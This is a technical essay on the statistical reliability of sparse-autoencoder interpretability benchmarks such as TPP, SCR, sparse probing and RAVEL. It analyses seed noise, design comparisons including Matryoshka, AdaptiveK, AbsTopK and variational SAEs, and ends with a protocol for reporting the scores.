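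The audit's introduction overstates the training evidence against TPP by claiming that TPP gets worse the more an SAE trains, which is true when N is 50 or more but not at N = 10. At N = 10, the case against TPP rests on noise and on a lack of correlation in one synthetic model. This doesn't prove that TPP is useless at small N, but the evidence in its favor is also thin. TPP scores separate a working dictionary from a badly broken one, and they rise early in training. Neither fact shows that TPP can identify the better of two reasonable dictionaries, which is what researchers use it for.

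Chanin also co-authored SAEBench, working on its absorption test, and was first author on *SynthSAEBench*. Hostility is therefore an unlikely motive for the criticism of SAEBench. But the audit judges the tests against a synthetic model that Chanin helped to build, so a replication on an independent one would be valuable.

Version 0.6.0 of the *SAE Bench* package includes both TPP and SCR, and its documentation contains no warning about either. This version predates the audit, so it doesn't show how the maintainers responded to the advice.

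Researchers who follow the advice lose the two quick tests of whether deleting latents removes a concept. Sparse probing can't replace them because it ignores the decoder. RAVEL tests the decoder, and its final score improves with training, but it is slower and covers fewer concepts. Chanin also couldn't check RAVEL against known features, because it needs a real language model to answer its questions.

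## How large must a difference be, and which published rankings survive?

The public SAEBench results give the 16k Gemma Scope dictionary a TPP score of 0.025 at N = 10. When Chanin tested the same dictionary five more times, it averaged 0.037. The 65k dictionary's new average was 0.025. A reader could conclude that the two dictionaries were equally good by comparing the 16k dictionary's public score with the 65k dictionary's new average, or that the 16k dictionary was almost 50 percent better by using the new averages for both.

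Neither dictionary changed between these tests. To judge a published gap between scores, we need to know how much a score varies when we repeat the test, and how much more it varies when we retrain a dictionary with the same design.

### Testing the same dictionary again

Chanin ran each test five times per dictionary, with a new random seed each time and without reusing stored activations. A new seed can change which texts the test uses and how its probes train. Reseed noise is the variation this causes.

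Suppose two equally good dictionaries each get one score, and each score varies with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2$, so in 95 percent of comparisons the difference stays within $1.96\sqrt2\,\sigma \approx 2.77\sigma$. Five runs give only a rough estimate $s$ of $\sigma$. To allow for that, the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom replaces 1.96 with 2.78, and the smallest reliable gap becomes

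$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt2\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

For the 65k dictionary, this gives:

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
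| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

Sparse probing is three times as noisy at k = 1 as at k = 5, probably because a new sample of texts can change which latent has the largest difference in averages. If such a change lowered accuracy by 30 points in one of the 35 tasks, the overall score would fall by 0.009, which is the standard deviation in the table. At k = 5, the better latent would probably still be among the five that the probe uses.

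The sae-probes version's score varies far less from run to run, which Chanin attributes to its larger set of tasks and its tuned penalty. The number of tasks explains only part of the difference. If every task were equally noisy and independent, going from 35 to 113 tasks would reduce the standard deviation from 0.009 to about 0.005, but the reported value is 0.001. The texts may also change less from run to run. In that case, the low reseed noise would partly reflect a fixed choice of texts, and a new collection of tasks could move the score by more than 0.004.

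For TPP at the usual values of N, the gap needed can be larger than the score itself:

| Dictionary | TPP, N = 10 | Gap needed | TPP, N = 20 | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 65k | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.063 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16k | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| GPT-2 small, 32k | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32k | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.014 |

On Gemma-2-2B, one run at N = 10 can't reliably distinguish either dictionary from a useless one. Even if the useless dictionary always scored exactly zero, the 16k dictionary would need a score of $2.78 \times 0.015 = 0.042$, and its average is 0.037. The $\sqrt2$ drops out here because only one of the two scores would vary.

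The other two dictionaries are much less noisy. Chanin writes that reseed noise differs by up to about a factor of two between the four dictionaries, but for TPP at N = 20 the standard deviation is about 15 times as large on the 16k Gemma dictionary as on the GPT-2 one. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is imprecise (the true value could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate), but not enough to explain a factor of 15. Researchers should therefore measure the noise on their own dictionaries instead of using a threshold from another one.

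The choice of test texts is probably not the main source of TPP's noise. If a deletion changes a probe's answer on a tenth of 1,000 texts, the choice of texts contributes a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/1000} \approx 0.009$ for that probe. Averaging over ten classes reduces this to about 0.003, compared with the 0.021 that Chanin measured at N = 50. Most of the remaining noise presumably comes from retraining the probes, which changes both the classifiers and the latents that attribution selects. If so, training several sets of probes would reduce the noise more than adding test texts.

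### How much do more seeds help?

Averaging over S seeds for each dictionary shrinks the smallest reliable gap to $t\,s\sqrt{2/S}$, the formula used earlier for the shuffled decoder. The multiplier $t$ also falls as S grows, because more runs give a better estimate of the noise. The gap must be at least $2.78 \times \sqrt{2/3} \approx 2.3$ standard deviations with three seeds and $2.31 \times \sqrt{2/5} \approx 1.5$ with five.

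Chanin gives the same formula but reports the results as 1.6 and 1.0. These values leave out the $\sqrt2$, so they understate the gap needed by about 30 percent.

The error changes the conclusion for the two Gemma Scope dictionaries at N = 20, where their five-seed averages differ by 0.024 and their combined standard deviation is 0.019. The printed multiplier gives a threshold of 0.019, which would make the narrower dictionary's lead reliable. The correct threshold is 0.027, so the lead could be noise. At N = 50, the lead is 0.044 and the correct threshold is 0.034, so the lead is reliable. At N = 10, the lead is only 0.012, and each dictionary would need about ten seeds to show that it is reliable, even if the averages stayed the same.

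Repeating TPP takes longer than the two minutes per SAE that SAEBench reports, because each new seed also requires repeating the setup. Chanin reports 20 to 40 minutes per run, even on an H100, which is much faster than the graphics card SAEBench used.

Using the same seeds for every dictionary may reduce the computation needed. Two dictionaries for the same layer can share texts and probes. If one set of probes is easy to damage, both scores rise and the difference between them changes less. The relevant noise is then the standard deviation of the per-seed differences. The thresholds above assume independent seeds and could be too strict for such a comparison. But a comparison that uses only one shared set of probes doesn't show whether another set would favour the other dictionary.

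### Training the same design again

Testing one dictionary many times shows how good that dictionary is. A claim about a design also has to allow for luck in training, since the same recipe with another seed produces a different dictionary. If $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ are the standard deviations from the two sources, the variance of an average score is

$$\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2}{S} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{test}}^2}{S}$$

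The first expression applies to one dictionary tested S times, and the second to S dictionaries tested once each. If both standard deviations are 0.010 and S is 5, the average has a standard deviation of 0.011 in the first case and 0.006 in the second, because retesting one dictionary does not reduce the training term.

Chanin measured this variation with four versions of the Matryoshka SAE. They differed only in how many randomly chosen nested dictionaries the loss included at each training step, from one to four. Researchers often use a benchmark to tune small settings like this. Each version had 32,768 latents and an L0 of 100, and Chanin trained it from three seeds on 300 million tokens.

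A different version scored best under each of the three seeds for TPP at N = 10 and N = 20, sparse probing at k = 1, and SCR at N = 10. If the best of the four versions were chosen at random for each seed, all three would differ $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac24 = 37.5$ percent of the time, so this result alone doesn't show that a score is uninformative, and Chanin doesn't treat it as independent evidence.

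A more informative analysis splits each score's variance into three parts: differences between versions, differences between seeds of the same version, and movement between checkpoints of one training run. The version's share is

$$\frac{V_{\text{version}}}{V_{\text{version}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

Chanin uses 0.20 as the cutoff for a reliable difference between versions, a level this share exceeded in fewer than one in a thousand simulations with pure noise. Seven of 34 scores pass this cutoff: four measures that SAEBench groups with reconstruction, sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL.

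The simulations treat all 108 scores per test as independent, but the nine checkpoints from each run share a seed. A score that depends heavily on the seed can therefore produce a large version share by chance. A standard analysis of variance avoids this by treating each run as one observation. It divides three times the variance between versions by the variance between seeds. With four versions and three seeds, the ratio is significant at the 5 percent level if it exceeds about 4.1. The last column below gives approximate ratios calculated from the published shares.

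| Score | Version | Seed | Checkpoint | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 10 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 8 |
| RAVEL | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 3 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 2 |
| TPP, N = 20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 1 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 15 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.6 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.2 |

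The sae-probes results hold up, but the RAVEL result doesn't. RAVEL scores vary about as much between training seeds as between the versions being compared, and the rankings from different seeds have an average correlation of only 0.20. Retesting the same dictionary changes its RAVEL score very little, so the low reseed noise in the first table is weak evidence that a new training run would give the same winner.

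TPP at N = 500 shows the opposite pattern. Its version share is tiny because the score changes so much during training, yet the same version scores highest in all three seeds. That version also has the best reconstruction. However, the score falls as training continues, so the top version is the one whose score has fallen least.

Three training runs per design are too few for some statistical tests. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, compare designs with a permutation test, which pools the scores of both designs, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often the groups differ as much as the designs did. With n runs per design, the smallest possible p-value is $2/\binom{2n}{n}$. For three runs this is 0.10, so the test can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold even if every run of one design outscores every run of the other. For four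 runs it is 0.03. Baker and Li use 13 runs because they want to meet a much stricter threshold.

They also found that details of the code can matter more than the seed. Changing only the decoder's initial scale shifted the explained variance by about 23 times its typical variation between seeds. If a new design and its baseline come from different codebases, such details could produce a gap that would persist across repeated runs.

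### Do the tests agree with one another?

If several noisy tests ranked the same dictionary highest, their agreement could make up for the weakness of each. Chanin checked for such agreement by ranking four dictionaries on every score and calculating the rank correlation between each pair of scores. Chanin excluded scores whose differences between dictionaries couldn't be distinguished from their variation between checkpoints.

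For the BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries with L0 values of 50 and 100, the average correlation was 0.44. Two tests would have a correlation of 0.4 if they ranked the same dictionary first out of four, but the one ranked last on the first test came second on the other, with the remaining two in the same order. For the four similar Matryoshka versions, the average was only 0.08, so one test's ranking was almost no help in predicting another's.

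The rankings from sparse probing at k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4 on the similar versions. Chanin calls this a stark disagreement, but two random rankings of four items have a correlation of −0.4 or lower more than a third of the time. The average correlation over many pairs of scores is better evidence than the correlation for any one pair, although it also includes TPP at different values of N as separate scores.

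These results support using the suite to compare clearly different designs, but not to choose between minor variants of one design. The comparisons in papers that propose a new SAE often fall between these two cases.

### The lead of Matryoshka dictionaries

The best-known ranking from SAEBench puts Matryoshka dictionaries first on disentanglement. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs on Gemma-2-2B, and Matryoshka scored best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, especially at L0 values from 40 to 200. They used N = 20 for SCR and TPP. They trained all designs on the same data in the same order, which removes one source of accidental differences, but they don't mention repeating the training with different seeds.

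The reported lead on SCR and absorption is 30 to 40 percent. For the Gemma Scope dictionaries, the smallest reliable gap between two single-seed SCR scores at N = 20 is about 12 percent of the score, so a lead of that size is well outside reseed noise. Luck in training is also an unlikely explanation, because the dictionaries at L0 targets of 40, 80 and 160 come from separate training runs, and a design would have to be lucky several times to lead across that range.

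For TPP, Karvonen and colleagues plot the scores by design but don't state the size of the lead. If the noise resembles that of the Gemma Scope dictionaries, a lead at a single L0 would have to be at least 0.06 to 0.08 to be reliable, and a lead averaged over three L0 values at least about 0.04 or 0.05. Choosing the best of several designs makes chance leads more likely. With seven equally good designs and independent noise, the best and worst scores would differ by 2.7 standard deviations on average, which is 0.04 to 0.06 here. Shared probes may reduce these figures, but nobody has published the noise in the differences between designs.

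In Chanin's comparison of BatchTopK and Matryoshka, TPP distinguished the designs best at N = 50 and 100. Chanin divided the spread in scores between dictionaries by the typical change between checkpoints. This ratio was 3.0 to 3.9 at N = 50 and 100, but only 1.1 to 1.6 at N = 5, 10 and 500. However, the score falls during training at N = 50 and 100, so the settings that separate the designs most clearly are hard to interpret as measures of quality.

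The overall ranking holds even if TPP is excluded. The strongest evidence for it is that Bussmann and colleagues found absorption to be far rarer in Matryoshka dictionaries than in BatchTopK ones. However, the ranking holds for Gemma-2-2B at moderate sparsity, not for SAEs in general. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka often loses its lead, and on Pythia-160M its SCR advantage disappears.

### AdaptiveK and AbsTopK

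Most SAEs use a similar number of latents for easy and difficult text. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) proposes choosing the number based on the text's complexity. A language model rates training texts for complexity, a linear probe learns to predict the rating from the activation, and the SAE keeps between 20 and 320 latents depending on the prediction. Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK beats most other designs on TPP and scores much higher on SCR, but that Matryoshka also does well on TPP.

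The test used N = 10 and N = 20 on layer 3 of Pythia-160M. The scores are shown in charts, without numerical gaps or repeated seeds. Of the models Chanin tested, GPT-2 small is the closest in size to Pythia-160M, and for that model a single-seed gap of about 0.012 would be reliable at N = 10. A lead visible on a chart could well be larger than this, so noise from reseeding is not the main objection.

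Training is a bigger concern. Yao and colleagues trained AdaptiveK and the baselines on 250,000 activations, about 15 for each of the 16,384 latents. SAEBench trained on 2,000 times as many, and even its first checkpoint after the start of training came at 5 million tokens. A design that learns faster could lead at 250,000 and fall behind with more training. Yao and colleagues also took activations only from the last token of each text, while TPP scores latents on all the tokens in a text.

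Sparsity is a further problem, because AdaptiveK has no fixed L0. On Gemma-2-2B, it used an average of 214 latents per text, near the top of the range most researchers use, and TPP tends to favour higher L0. The TopK baselines ranged from 20 to 640 active latents, so the fair comparison is with those at 160 and 320. A lead over a baseline with 40 would show little. The published evidence therefore doesn't establish that AdaptiveK separates concepts better than a fully trained dictionary of equal L0.

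In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) let one latent represent two opposite concepts. An ordinary latent is zero or positive, so "male" and "female" need two latents. AbsTopK keeps the latents with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so one latent can be positive for "male" and negative for "female". Zhu and colleagues report that it outperforms TopK and JumpReLU over seven probing and steering tasks on four language models. A lucky seed is a less likely explanation for results that repeat across four models than for a single comparison.

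For deletion tests, however, the same N no longer means the same intervention. Deleting one signed gender latent removes what two ordinary latents carry, so N = 10 for AbsTopK can correspond to as many as 20 deletions for TopK. This would tend to raise the SCR score of AbsTopK, because gender is the cue to be removed. It could lower the TPP score, because if one latent is positive for dentists and negative for attorneys, deleting it damages both probes. Matching L0 doesn't solve the problem, since each active latent can still cover two concepts. A ranking of signed against ordinary dictionaries on SCR or TPP would be convincing only if it held when the ordinary dictionary was allowed twice as many deletions.

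### Two tests, two winners

Baker and Li provide the clearest case of SCR and TPP disagreeing. They study variational SAEs, whose encoder produces a mean and a spread for each latent and can sample a value from them. The version they scored uses a fixed spread and no sampling, so it is equivalent to a TopK SAE with a penalty on the squared size of its latents.

Baker and Li compared one variational dictionary with one ordinary TopK dictionary on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Both had 8,192 latents, but only 1,474 of the variational dictionary's were live. Having fewer live latents can make selective deletion easier, so they reduced the TopK dictionary to its 1,474 most-used latents. This matches the number of working latents but not L0. The scores are averages over N = 2, 5, 10 and 20 on the biographies, with professor and nurse as the class pair.

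| Test | Variational | Reduced TopK | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.102 | 0.020 | +0.082 | +0.024 to +0.150 |
| TPP | 0.106 | 0.191 | −0.085 | −0.090 to −0.081 |

The variational dictionary scores higher than the ordinary one on SCR and lower on TPP, by almost the same amount. Averaging the two differences would give approximately zero and hide the disagreement between the metrics.

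The intervals come from resampling the test texts 200 times, without training new probes. The TPP interval is very narrow, which fits the earlier estimate that test texts contribute little of TPP's noise, but it probably understates the full uncertainty. A rough check is to take the reseed noise on GPT-2 small and increase it, because this comparison covers only one dataset and one class pair. At N = 10, a reliable gap would then be about 0.02 for TPP and 0.06 for SCR. Both differences are larger than this, so the conflict is probably more than noise.

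Other data mostly showed the same pattern. The variational dictionary scored higher on SCR for seven of eight class pairs from the biographies and product reviews. The baseline scored higher on TPP for both datasets, although on the reviews the result depended on which 1,474 of its latents were kept. A new TopK dictionary trained with only 1,474 latents scored 0.203 on TPP, so cutting down a larger dictionary didn't create the baseline's advantage.

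Baker and Li could not explain the conflict. They had predicted that SCR would select rarely used latents and TPP frequently used ones, but both tests selected latents with similar rates of use. They point out that SCR is a ratio whose denominator can be small. If the biased probe is only 10 points less accurate than the ideal one, a one-point change in accuracy changes SCR by 0.10. That could explain SCR's wide interval, but not why its difference has the opposite sign.

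The squared penalty may partly explain the low TPP score. A contribution of size $c$ adds $c^2$ to the penalty if one latent carries it, but only $2(c/2)^2 = c^2/2$ if two latents with the same direction share it equally. The penalty therefore favors spreading a concept over several latents, and a deletion with small N would miss some of them. This spreading should also lower SCR, so it can't fully explain the low TPP score.

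The comparison doesn't establish which design is better, because it involves only one training run per design and only the baseline's training included a term that revives unused latents. Baker and Li limit their conclusion to these two dictionaries and note that reporting either test alone would have produced a confident claim.

A later revision of their paper cites Chanin's advice to avoid SCR and TPP but still reports both. That is reasonable here because the paper's result is that the tests disagree. Using either score to decide which method is best would be harder to justify.

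### A protocol for reporting the scores

A comparison of SAE designs that uses sparse probing or TPP would be much easier to trust if it followed these rules:

1. Train each design at least four times, and use the same code and data for the baseline. Three runs can't reach significance in a permutation test, and a change as small as the decoder's initial scale can outweigh the variation between seeds.
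2. Give each training run its own test seed, and use the same set of test seeds for every design. The spread between runs then includes both kinds of noise without extra testing. Report the differences seed by seed, since shared probes may make them steadier than the scores.
3. Plot scores against measured L0 at equal width. TPP favours dense dictionaries, so one pair of dictionaries with different L0 values can't show which design is better. For designs with a variable L0, compare against baselines near the average.
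4. Publish every value of k and N, and name the main one before running the test. At N = 10 the smallest reliable gap between two TPP scores can be larger than the scores themselves, while at N = 50 and above the score can fall as training continues. If latents can be negative, also compare at twice the N for ordinary dictionaries.
5. Print the targeted and untargeted losses beside each TPP score. The same score can come from precise but weak deletions or from strong ones that damage every probe.
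6. Include a dictionary with a frozen random encoder and one with a shuffled decoder. Random weights can score well above guessing on sparse probing, which also can't detect a shuffled decoder.
7. Report sae-probes along with the original sparse probing tasks, and give the accuracy of an ordinary probe on the same texts. The original version was too sensitive to the training seed to separate similar dictionaries at k = 1, and neither version shows by itself whether the SAE improves on a simpler method.
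8. Support any claim about deletion with a test of the model's own answers, such as RAVEL. TPP can reward an SAE for concepts that the model never uses, and on the variational dictionary it contradicted SCR.
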